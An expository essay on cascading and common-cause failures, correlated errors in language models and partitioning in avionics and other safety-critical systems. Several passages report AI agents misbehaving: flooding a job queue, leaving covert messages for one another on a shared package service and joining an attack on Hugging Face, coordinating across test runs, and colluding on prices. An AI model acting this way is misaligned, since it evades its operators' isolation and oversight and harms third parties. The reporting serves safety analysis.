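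One likely reason is that each failure uses up spare capacity elsewhere, which makes later failures more likely. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines, and *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) treats a line as failing when this surge exceeds its spare capacity. The simple model leaves out this effect, as well as repairs and the chance that two failed components share a neighbour.

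A simple branching process also treats all failures as alike. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) uses a version in which one type of failure can cause another. Suppose each type A failure causes on average 0.5 more of type A and 0.4 of type B, and vice versa. An engineer who counted only one type would conclude that each failure causes 0.5 more and expect a single failure to lead to two in total, including the first. Counting both types, each failure causes 0.9 more, and the expected total is ten. In a simulated grid, Qi and colleagues likewise found that the system was closer to the critical point, at which each failure causes one more on average, when they counted line outages, lost load and cut-off substations together.

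Some researchers doubt that blackouts resemble a branching process. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) simulated the German grid at moderate load and found that nearly 98% of blackouts involved a single loss of supply, when part of the network became disconnected, rather than a long series of small losses. The branching model therefore explains why the number of links matters better than it predicts the size of any particular blackout.

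### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at AWS disrupted services for more than 14 hours. It crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two automated processes updating the same address record.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines the name should point to, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so that one can continue if another fails.

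Just before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but it did not check again. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones, just as the late Enactor overwrote DynamoDB's address record with its outdated plan. The second Enactor then deleted that plan because of its age, which left the record empty. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

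From 11:48 p.m., programs that used this address could not open new connections to DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but most of the outage happened after that.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, manages its physical servers through leases that it must keep renewing, and the renewals depend on DynamoDB. During the outage, leases slowly expired. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management system tried to re-establish them, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added more work to the queue. The overload was now sustaining itself without the original fault, much like the retry loop that Alvaro and colleagues simulated. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying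 several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, which emptied its queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

The backlog then reached the service that connects new virtual machines to the network. Machines started without working connections and failed their health checks, although many of the components being checked were healthy. The results kept switching between pass and fail, so automation repeatedly removed capacity from service and put it back. This overloaded the health-checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. Engineers turned off the failover at 9:36 a.m. to bring healthy capacity back. EC2 was working normally by 1:50 p.m., and AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m.

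Fixing the race between the two Enactors would have prevented this outage but left the weakness in the lease system. Any other interruption to DynamoDB long enough for many leases to expire could have caused the same collapse. The services were also tightly coupled, so problems in one soon affected the next.

### AI agents and a job queue

A group of AI agents can produce such an overload without any initial fault. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

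An agent can sensibly try to get a job accepted by asking more often, but when every agent does this, the system becomes more congested and each has a stronger reason to ask again. Anthropic suggests that similarity between agents makes this worse, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared program the same name. The job queue figures come from a single run, so they are evidence that such a flood is possible but not of how often it would happen.

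Anthropic proposes a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and how readily the model cooperates. A limit built into the queue would not depend on either. For example, allowing each agent one request a minute would cut the traffic from a program that polls 30 times a second by a factor of 1,800.

### Slack, rate limits and circuit breakers

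Spare capacity helps a system recover from a shock before a feedback loop takes hold. The server that Alvaro and colleagues simulated could handle only 0.5 more requests a second than it received, so clearing a backlog of 100 would take 200 seconds even without retries. If new requests fall to 8 a second, the spare capacity rises to 2 a second and the same backlog clears in 50 seconds. In the simulation, which included retries, this reduction brought the server back to normal quickly. The drawback is that the server is idle about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

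A rate limit restricts how many requests a component sends or accepts in a given time. AWS used one to get its lease system working again, but customers who tried to start virtual machines then got "request limit exceeded" errors. AWS has since said it will make some of its limits tighten as the queue grows.

A client can also limit its own retries by waiting longer after each failed attempt, a method called exponential backoff. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that this eliminated the retry storm in their model but made answers slower. They prefer that the server answer original requests before retries, which avoids that delay. They argue that the usual response, turning clients away, doesn't fix the real cause, which is the order in which the server does its work. That is a good argument for designing systems differently, but operators whose system is already stuck may have to reduce the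 load.

A software circuit breaker temporarily cuts the link to a failing component. It counts failed calls to the component and, once there are too many, rejects further calls immediately instead of passing them on. After a pause it lets a trial call through, and if that succeeds it restores the link. While the link is cut, the loop gain through it is zero and the component has time to recover.

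It is hard to decide when to cut. The automatic failover at AWS similarly isolated components that appeared faulty, but it removed healthy ones because the health checks were wrong. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way. During the same outage, the company's customer support site failed to cut off a faulty system. The site was designed to bypass the system that supplied account information if that system stopped responding properly. The system kept responding but sent invalid data, so the bypass did not take effect, and the site locked out legitimate customers until 2:40 a.m.

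## Hidden links: shared resources and common causes

A hidden link is a way for components to affect one another that does not appear in any interface specification. In the AWS outage, the three Enactors had no interface with one another, but a fault in the address record they shared stopped them all.

Two components with no interface between them can affect each other through a resource they both use or through their surroundings. They can also fail together without affecting each other, because they have a common origin and contain the same fault. A partition can stop components from affecting each other through a shared resource, but it doesn't remove a fault that was in both from the start.

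### Shared resources

Two programs on one processor can interfere with each other even if neither sends the other data. One may overwrite the other's memory, or take so much processor time that the other misses a deadline, which is why aircraft designers partition both memory and processor time. Components that share a database, network or file store can likewise affect one another through what they leave in it and how much of it they use.

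Both happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes AI agents that the company meant to isolate from one another during training and testing. But they could all write to a service that supplied software packages, and they began leaving messages there for other agents to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* reports 1,206 agents and more than 70,000 messages, and says that over 700 agents took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. In early July, heavy use by the agents also took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, but within days the agents had set up a new message board on it. The company has since begun running model-written code in more isolated environments and cut off more of its riskier work from the internet. It also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models'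 reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing.

A diagram of this system would show 1,206 links, one from each agent to the package service. If every agent can leave something there for any other to read, the service also creates 1,206 × 1,205 / 2 = 726,615 possible links between pairs of agents. Rebuilding the service removed its contents but none of these links, because the agents could still write to it. If their access had truly been read-only, they could not have left messages, though they could still have slowed one another down by overloading the service.

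Data storage that persists between runs can connect components that never run at the same time. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

### The shared environment

Even when engineers can give each component its own copy of a resource, the components usually still share their surroundings. On Mars Polar Lander, the unfolding legs probably disturbed the touchdown sensors through the lander's structure. In a market, the surroundings include the prices everyone can see.

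Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each experiment had three to eight agents, which all had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel between them. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's prices.

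Matching prices do not prove collusion. In the textbook version of the game, competing sellers with equal costs undercut one another until they all charge that cost, while colluding sellers keep their common price above it. Anthropic calls the second result collusion too, but does not report the prices, so it is hard to judge how much the buyers lost. The experiment does show that removing the private channel did not make the sellers independent.

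The two booksellers whose programs drove up the price of a book about flies were linked in the same way, because each program responded to the other's public price. Removing the listings would break the link, but buyers need them. Publishing prices less often would add slack by slowing the sellers' responses, but it would also leave buyers with older information.

Anderson raises a related concern about agents that all work in one place, such as an AI company's main code repository. If something in the repository causes one agent to misbehave, it may have the same effect on every agent that reads it. He thinks AI companies underestimate this risk, but he does not claim that anyone has measured it.

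### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers often protect an important function by giving it two channels, either of which can do the job alone. This works well only if the channels rarely fail at the same time. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once for the same reason, such as a flood, a maintenance error or a flaw in their shared design. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the study of such failures and date the first guideline on modelling them to 1975.

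The simplest way to include them in a calculation is the beta-factor model. Suppose each channel fails with probability q, and a fraction β of its failures have a cause that disables both channels. The channels then fail together either through a common cause, with probability βq, or through two separate failures that happen to coincide:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)<sup>2</sup>.

If each of two redundant channels fails with probability 0.001 and all failures are independent, both fail with probability one in a million. If 5% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both, common-cause failures alone have a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. Independent failures of both channels add about 0.9 in a million, so the system is about 51 times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent.

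The table extends the example to a third channel, assuming that a common cause disables all three.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Total failures per million with two channels | Total failures per million with three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

With no common causes, adding a third channel makes total failure 1,000 times rarer. With a shared fraction of 5%, a third channel reduces the figure only from 51 to 50, while keeping two channels and cutting the shared fraction to 1% reduces it to 11. Engineers who want a safer system should therefore usually look for shared causes before they buy more equipment.

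The model is crude, since a real cause may disable two channels out of three, and Rausand and Lundteigen cover other models that allow for this. The model also needs a value for β, which engineers estimate partly from records of past failures. For design faults in software, β can be close to 1, because two copies of one program give the same wrong answer to the same input, however far apart the computers are.

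### Programs written independently

N-version programming is an attempt to give software the benefits of redundancy. Separate teams write several programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a variant with two programs and no vote to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the control system if the programs disagreed.

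The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong.

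Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One of these faults was in a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

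The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher could not explain them. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest. The faults may have coincided because some parts of any problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. If so, the common cause was the problem itself, and separating the programmers could not have removed it.

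Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually on a small program with too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults. In their own experiment, six teams wrote programs in six languages, and only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

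In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because voting fails when programs go wrong on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

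The evidence therefore favours Knight and Leveson on independence, but it also shows that voting can be worthwhile even when programs do not fail independently, which they never denied. In their experiment, a single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while a group of three with a majority vote failed about 40 times. Voting thus removed about 94% of the failures, but if the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed only about once in a million.

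That gap matters most where the safety target is very strict. US aviation rules in practice allow critical systems no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separate programs fail independently at such low rates. An engineer who reaches the target by multiplying the programs' failure probabilities is relying on that assumption.

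### Programs written by AI agents

AI models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 initial tests. More than half of these programs passed all of the million tests that followed, but two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115 inputs.

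Geometry was again the main difficulty. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. This can give the wrong answer when the points form an obtuse triangle, because a smaller circle can contain them. Programs in all three languages, and from most of the coding tools, had errors in this part of the task.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of the reduction came from outvoting one program, whose 10,469 failures had added 218 to the original average. Voting was much less effective against errors that several programs shared. The worst 5% of single programs failed at least 429 times each, compared with 419 for the worst 5% of groups.

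*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions, so rewriting the same model's program in another language adds little protection.

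### Language models that share mistakes

The overlap extends beyond programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

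Even unrelated models would sometimes agree on a wrong answer, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about seven percentage points on one set and two on the other. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying a second model from another company therefore helps, but perhaps less than a buyer would expect.

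More recent work disagrees about how much a model's family matters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says different suppliers may produce similar models because they train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base model, and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring the correlation directly, and again whenever a model changes.

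A simple formula shows what such correlations do to a vote. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

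The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If their votes had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases. Kohli checked whether hard questions explained the shortfall, measuring difficulty by disagreement among 100 human annotators. Difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall on any of the three datasets, and much less on the main one.

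A vote can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best model alone. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time and often outvoted the models that were right.

Correlations between pairs of components can also understate how often all of them fail together. Suppose components A and B each fail on half of all inputs, independently of each other, and C fails whenever A and B both fail or both work. Each pair is independent, so any two components fail together on a quarter of inputs. But all three also fail together on a quarter of inputs, twice as often as they would if all three were independent. If C instead fails only when exactly one of A and B fails, the figures for pairs are the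 same, but the three never all fail together.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share expected from the models' pairwise correlations. The true rate is uncertain because the test had so few problems, and Chen puts it between 3% and 8%. No method of choosing among the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, could have scored above 94.8% on that test.

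These shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Anderson recommends always using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family. The evidence on correlation suggests this is sensible but leaves many shared errors in place.

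### Similar choices

A common origin can cause trouble even when no component makes a mistake. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop", which was a reasonable name for a first version. In another experiment, Anthropic told a group of agents to each make something impressive, and over half built a compiler or a program that simulates light to draw images. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

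Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model. When agents start from the same position, keeping them apart can make collisions more likely, because an agent that cannot see which names are taken cannot avoid them. A designer can prevent name collisions by assigning each agent a different name in advance.

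## Partitioning: keeping faults inside one component

The surest way to stop components from interfering through a shared resource is to give each one its own. Aircraft makers long built avionics, the electronics that help fly and manage an aircraft, on this principle. Each main function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust), had its own computer system. Engineers call this a federated architecture. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) explains that a fault in one function was unlikely to spread because the functions shared very little. They did exchange data, but engineers could design each function to detect and tolerate bad data from the others.

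In the newer design, integrated modular avionics, several functions run on one shared computer system. A faulty function could disturb the others through the shared processor and memory, or send commands to the equipment they control. The other functions can do little to prevent this, since they depend on the same computer. Partitioning has to restore the protection that separate computers provided automatically.

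### Why aircraft makers chose shared computers

Separate computers add weight and cost money to buy, install, cool and maintain. According to Rushby, the major functions of a large airliner could use as many as 50 processors. Critical functions need several copies in case one fails, typically four or more for the primary flight controls and three for the autopilot. Yet there was little spare capacity because each processor served only one function, and a single faulty processor could keep the aircraft on the ground.

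A shared system can pool its spares. If five functions each need three working processors, an aircraft with separate computers needs 20 processors to be sure it can take off with one faulty processor, because each function must have its own spare. With a shared pool, 16 are enough. In the systems Rushby described, the computer assigned processors to functions only at start-up, so a spare could not take over in flight.

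Shared computers also promised better coordination between functions such as the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sometimes worked against each other.

Partitioning makes a shared computer cheaper to certify. Regulators grade avionics software from level A, where a malfunction could contribute to a catastrophe, down to level E, where it would not affect safety. Without partitions, a fault in a minor program could bring down a critical one, so if any program on the computer needs level A scrutiny, they all do. Rushby points out that this requirement discourages designers from adding useful extras such as continuous self-tests. With partitions, each program needs only the level of scrutiny that matches the harm its own failure could cause.

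He recommends partitions even between two level A programs, because it is harder to show that a program has no unwanted side effects than to show that it does its job. A program may still do its job while overwriting another program's memory.

*Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) cites the Boeing 777 as a notable success for the shared design. By 2023, the design was the industry standard, according to *State-of-the-Art Technologies for Integrated Modular Avionics and the Way Ahead* by Lukić, Ahlbrecht and colleagues.

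Sharing a computer still creates a common cause of failure that partitions cannot remove. Krodel and Romanski give the example of air traffic control communications and flight management, which can partly stand in for each other in an emergency. If both run on one computer and it breaks down, the crew loses both. The only protection against that is to run copies on separate hardware.

### What a partition has to achieve

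Rushby proposes a "Gold Standard" for partitioning. A partitioned system should confine faults as effectively as an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all data between partitions.

Engineers can't test an imaginary system, so Rushby also gives a testable version of the requirement, which he credits to engineers at the avionics company Collins. The software in one partition must behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. Engineers can then test a program with the other partitions empty, and the results still hold when those partitions are full. Rushby's example of components A, B and C lacked this property, so adding C invalidated a result that engineers had proved about A and B.

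Computer security researchers have a precise form of this requirement, called noninterference. Suppose B must not influence A. Take any sequence of inputs to the system, and make a second sequence by deleting every input to B. A must produce the same outputs in both cases. Engineers do not have to try every sequence, because three conditions on single steps are enough to guarantee the result:

- If two states of the system look the same to A, A produces the same output in both.
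- If two states look the same to A, they still look the same to A after the system receives any one input.
- An input to B never changes what A can see.

*A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* adapted such methods to shared aircraft computers and tried them on three candidate designs. The conditions above cover what A outputs but not how long A takes, so timing needs a separate argument. They also need an exception for permitted messages, since most aircraft functions depend on data from other functions.

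### Protecting memory and devices

Space partitioning stops the software in one partition from changing another partition's memory or commanding that partition's devices. Programs run in a restricted mode, in which hardware called the memory management unit checks every memory access against a table of permitted addresses. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change the table. When one partition's turn ends, the kernel saves the program's working values, loads those of the next partition and switches to that partition's permissions.

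Partitions can still exchange data through a buffer that the sender can write to and the receiver can only read. Each pair of partitions needs its own buffer, because if A and B both wrote to one buffer for C, a fault in A could destroy B's messages.

Programs control most devices by reading and writing at particular memory addresses, so the same table can reserve a device for one partition. When several partitions send commands to one device, a separate partition has to manage the device and check the commands. Rushby attributes the loss of the Clementine spacecraft to an unchecked data line. A software fault sent garbage along the line, and an attached device took the garbage as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

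Some devices can write to memory directly, bypassing the memory management unit. A faulty program could make such a device overwrite another partition's data. One remedy is to cut some of the device's address lines, or hold them at fixed values, so that it can physically reach only its own partition's memory.

All the partitions depend on the kernel, so a kernel fault could compromise them all. Rushby therefore favours a minimal kernel, with most operating system services running separately inside each partition. A fault in those services then affects only one partition, and engineers have less software to check to the highest standard.

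### A fixed schedule: ARINC 653

Time partitioning ensures that each partition gets its share of processor time on schedule. The usual standard is ARINC 653, which the aviation industry first published in 1997. According to Krodel and Romanski, the company that assembles the system writes a table of each partition's time windows, and the operating system follows this table in a repeating cycle called the major frame.

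Suppose the cycle lasts 100 milliseconds (ms). Partition A runs from 0 to 40 ms, B from 40 to 70 ms and C from 70 to 90 ms, which leaves 10 ms spare. At 45 ms, a program in B enters an endless loop.

Without time partitioning, the program could keep the processor indefinitely, and A and C might never run again. Under the fixed schedule, a timer that B cannot change goes off at 70 ms, and the kernel takes back the processor. C then starts on time, and so does A at 100 ms. B goes on wasting its 30 ms in every cycle, but A still gets 40% of the processor's time and C gets 20%.

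The runaway program cannot extend its window, use the spare 10 ms or write to the memory of A or C. It can stop other tasks in B from running, because the partition does not protect B's tasks from one another. It can also stop B from sending fresh data, or send useless messages over any channel B is allowed to use.

ARINC 653 limits the harm such messages can do, because its configuration tables fix which partitions each channel connects. On a sampling channel, each new message replaces the last, so a flood leaves only the latest message to read. On a queuing channel, messages wait to be read, so a flood can fill the queue. Rushby recommends a quota on the requests a partition accepts from each other partition.

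He favours a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz for dealing with data that has stopped arriving, in which the sender attaches an expiry time to each reading. If oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%, a reading stays valid for 500 ms. Suppose B took such a reading at 44 ms, just before the program hung. C can safely use it in its windows starting at 70, 170, 270, 370 and 470 ms. At 570 ms, C finds that the reading has expired and can switch to another source.

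The operating system also includes a health monitor, which responds to faults according to its configuration table. It might ignore a fault, restart one process, restart the partition or reset the whole system. In the example, restarting B could stop the loop without disturbing A or C, while a full reset would interrupt all three.

A timer meant to catch stuck programs gives no protection if a stuck program can keep resetting it. Rushby describes a design fault on the Magellan spacecraft that left a program in a loop that did nothing except reset the timer.

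Interrupts, the signals that devices send when they need attention, can also disrupt the schedule. Suppose a faulty device belonging to B sends 10,000 interrupts a second, and the kernel takes 10 microseconds to record each one. During A's 40 ms window, 400 interrupts would use up 4 ms, a tenth of A's time. Designers therefore block interrupts for partitions that are not running, or have each partition check its devices when its turn comes. Both methods can delay the response to an event. If an event meant for A arrives just after 40 ms, it waits 60 ms for A's next window.

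### Several cores, shared memory

A processor with one core runs one program at a time, so no other partition is running during A's window. A multicore processor runs several programs at once. Partition A may get its full 40 ms on one core, but it can get less done in that time if programs on other cores compete with it for memory. The cores usually share a bus, which carries data to and from main memory, and a cache, which is a small, fast store for recently used data.

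Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, measured how severe this can be. They ran a program on one core of a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap four-core computer, while programs on the other three cores wrote to memory as fast as possible. The first program took up to 346 times as long as it did alone. With that slowdown, a 1 ms job would take 346 ms, or nearly nine of A's 40 ms windows.

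Bechtel and Yun then divided the cache equally between the cores, so that none could push out another's data. The share of the program's cache requests that failed to find their data fell from 20% to 0.3%, but the slowdown was about as bad as before. They traced the problem to a small buffer inside the cache, which holds data waiting to go back to main memory. The cores still shared this buffer, and when it filled up, the cache stopped accepting requests from all of them.

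A rate limit on each core's writes to memory did prevent these attacks. A separate, higher limit on reads kept ordinary programs from slowing down much.

The 346 figure is close to a worst case, because Bechtel and Yun designed both the attacking programs and the victim to put pressure on the cache. An older Raspberry Pi showed no significant slowdown under the same attack. *Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms* (2016) cites a much milder result: cache interference on a four-core processor raised response times by up to 40%. With a 40% increase, a job that takes 25 ms alone would take 35 ms and still fit into A's window, but one that takes 30 ms would take 42 ms and miss its deadline.

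These hidden links can be hard to find. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, found that even a cache belonging to a single core may not be private. In the Raspberry Pi 4, data in a core's own cache must also be in the shared cache, so if another core pushes the data out of the shared cache, the first core can lose its own copy.

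VanderLeest and Thompson (2020), in *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics*, describe a customer's eight-core system on which a single test program, written to load the cache heavily, stalled the entire operating system. They work for Rapita, a company that sells tools for such tests, so they have an interest in stressing the danger. But they also acknowledge that testing can't cover every combination of memory accesses, and that a processor may contain undocumented shared resources.

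### What aviation regulators expect

The European and US regulators have issued nearly identical guidance on multicore processors, EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), also known as AC 20-193. Neither is compulsory, but EASA requires any alternative method to be equally safe. The guidance applies to processors with at least two active cores when the hardware or any of the software is at level A, B or C. For levels A and B, the company seeking approval should:

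- identify every "interference channel" through which programs on different cores could affect one another, and verify its protection against them
- allocate the processor's shared resources and check that demand never exceeds supply, even in the worst case
- show that every program works correctly and finishes in time when all the software is running
- provide a way to detect failures within the processor and contain their effects, which may include a "safety net" independent of the processor

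A company that proves its partitions robust can test each program separately. Partitions are robust in time if none exceeds its allotted processor time, whether the other cores are idle or busy. Without proof of robustness, the company has to test programs together on the real processor unless it shows that it has dealt with the interference affecting them.

The rules are less strict for Level C systems. Their makers can skip the search for interference channels if the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning, but then they are not allowed to test programs separately.

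The guidance gives companies a strong incentive to build good partitions, because separate testing saves a great deal of work. Its weak point is the search for interference channels, which can only be as complete as the company's knowledge of the chip. If the company learns of a new channel later in the project, the FAA expects it to deal with that channel like the others.

### Freedom from interference in cars

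Car makers face a similar problem when programs of different importance share a computer. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, requires "freedom from interference" between them, which means that no failure in one can cascade into another and break a safety requirement. Without it, all the software on the computer has to meet the strictest standard that applies to any of it, as in an aircraft.

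The standard groups the ways in which software can interfere under three headings, which correspond closely to the protections in ARINC 653.

| Kind of interference | Examples of faults | Closest protection in ARINC 653 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | A program blocks another or takes too much processor time | Fixed windows, enforced by a timer |
| Memory | A program overwrites another's data | Memory protection for each partition |
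| Exchange of information | A message is late, lost, repeated, corrupted or sent to the wrong receiver | Fixed channels between partitions |

Fixed channels do not prevent all the faults in the last row, so car makers commonly add checks to the messages. A counter reveals lost or repeated messages, a checksum reveals most corrupted ones, and a time limit reveals late ones.

Freedom from interference is a weaker requirement than Rushby's Gold Standard. His workshop slides, *Partitioning and Protection Breakout Session*, include certification authorities' distinction between two kinds of protection. Component X is "strictly protected" from Y if nothing Y does affects X's operation, and "safely protected" if nothing Y does affects X's safety properties. ISO 26262 requires safe protection, so an entertainment program may slow the braking program as long as the brakes still respond in time. On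 a multicore processor, safe protection is easier to achieve than strict protection, but engineers have to know every deadline that matters.

ISO 26262 also defines "independence", which requires freedom from interference and also rules out common-cause failures, such as two copies of one program failing because of the same bug. A safety argument that depends on one element working when another fails therefore has to show independence.

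### Independence in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have been more reluctant to let important functions share equipment. A reactor's control system keeps the plant running normally, while its protection system shuts the reactor down if a measurement passes a safe limit. US rules require the two systems to be separate enough that the protection system remains fully adequate if any single control component fails.

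US regulations adopted the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems. The standard requires three kinds of independence. The redundant parts of the safety system must be independent of one another, the safety system must withstand the effects of the accident it is meant to handle, and failures in other systems must not stop it from working. Data can pass from the protection system to the control system only through an isolation device that keeps faults from travelling back. The standard counts this device as part of the safety system, much as aviation guidance requires partitioning software to meet the highest assurance level of any program it separates.

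In 2009, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff issued guidance on digital communication between these systems. It advises that a safety channel should not need information or resources from outside its own division to do its job. A separate processor should handle communications, and the processor that performs the safety function should accept no interrupts from outside. The safety program then keeps running even if a flood of network messages overwhelms the communications processor.

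Aviation practice mostly protects functions from one another, because many of them are critical. The nuclear rules mainly protect the safety system from everything else, and can be stricter about sharing partly because a protection system has a narrow task. It can trigger a reactor shutdown using its own sensors, whereas a flight management system needs data from many parts of the aircraft.

### What partitioning cannot stop

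A partition blocks routes that the designers did not intend, but it has to let permitted messages through. Suppose component B measures airspeed and sends it to component A every cycle. If the reading sticks at 250 knots, each message still arrives on time, in the right format and with a valid checksum. Component A could reject a reading of 2,500 knots as impossible, but 250 knots is plausible. To detect the fault, it needs something to compare the reading with, such as a second sensor or a calculation of how the speed should be changing.

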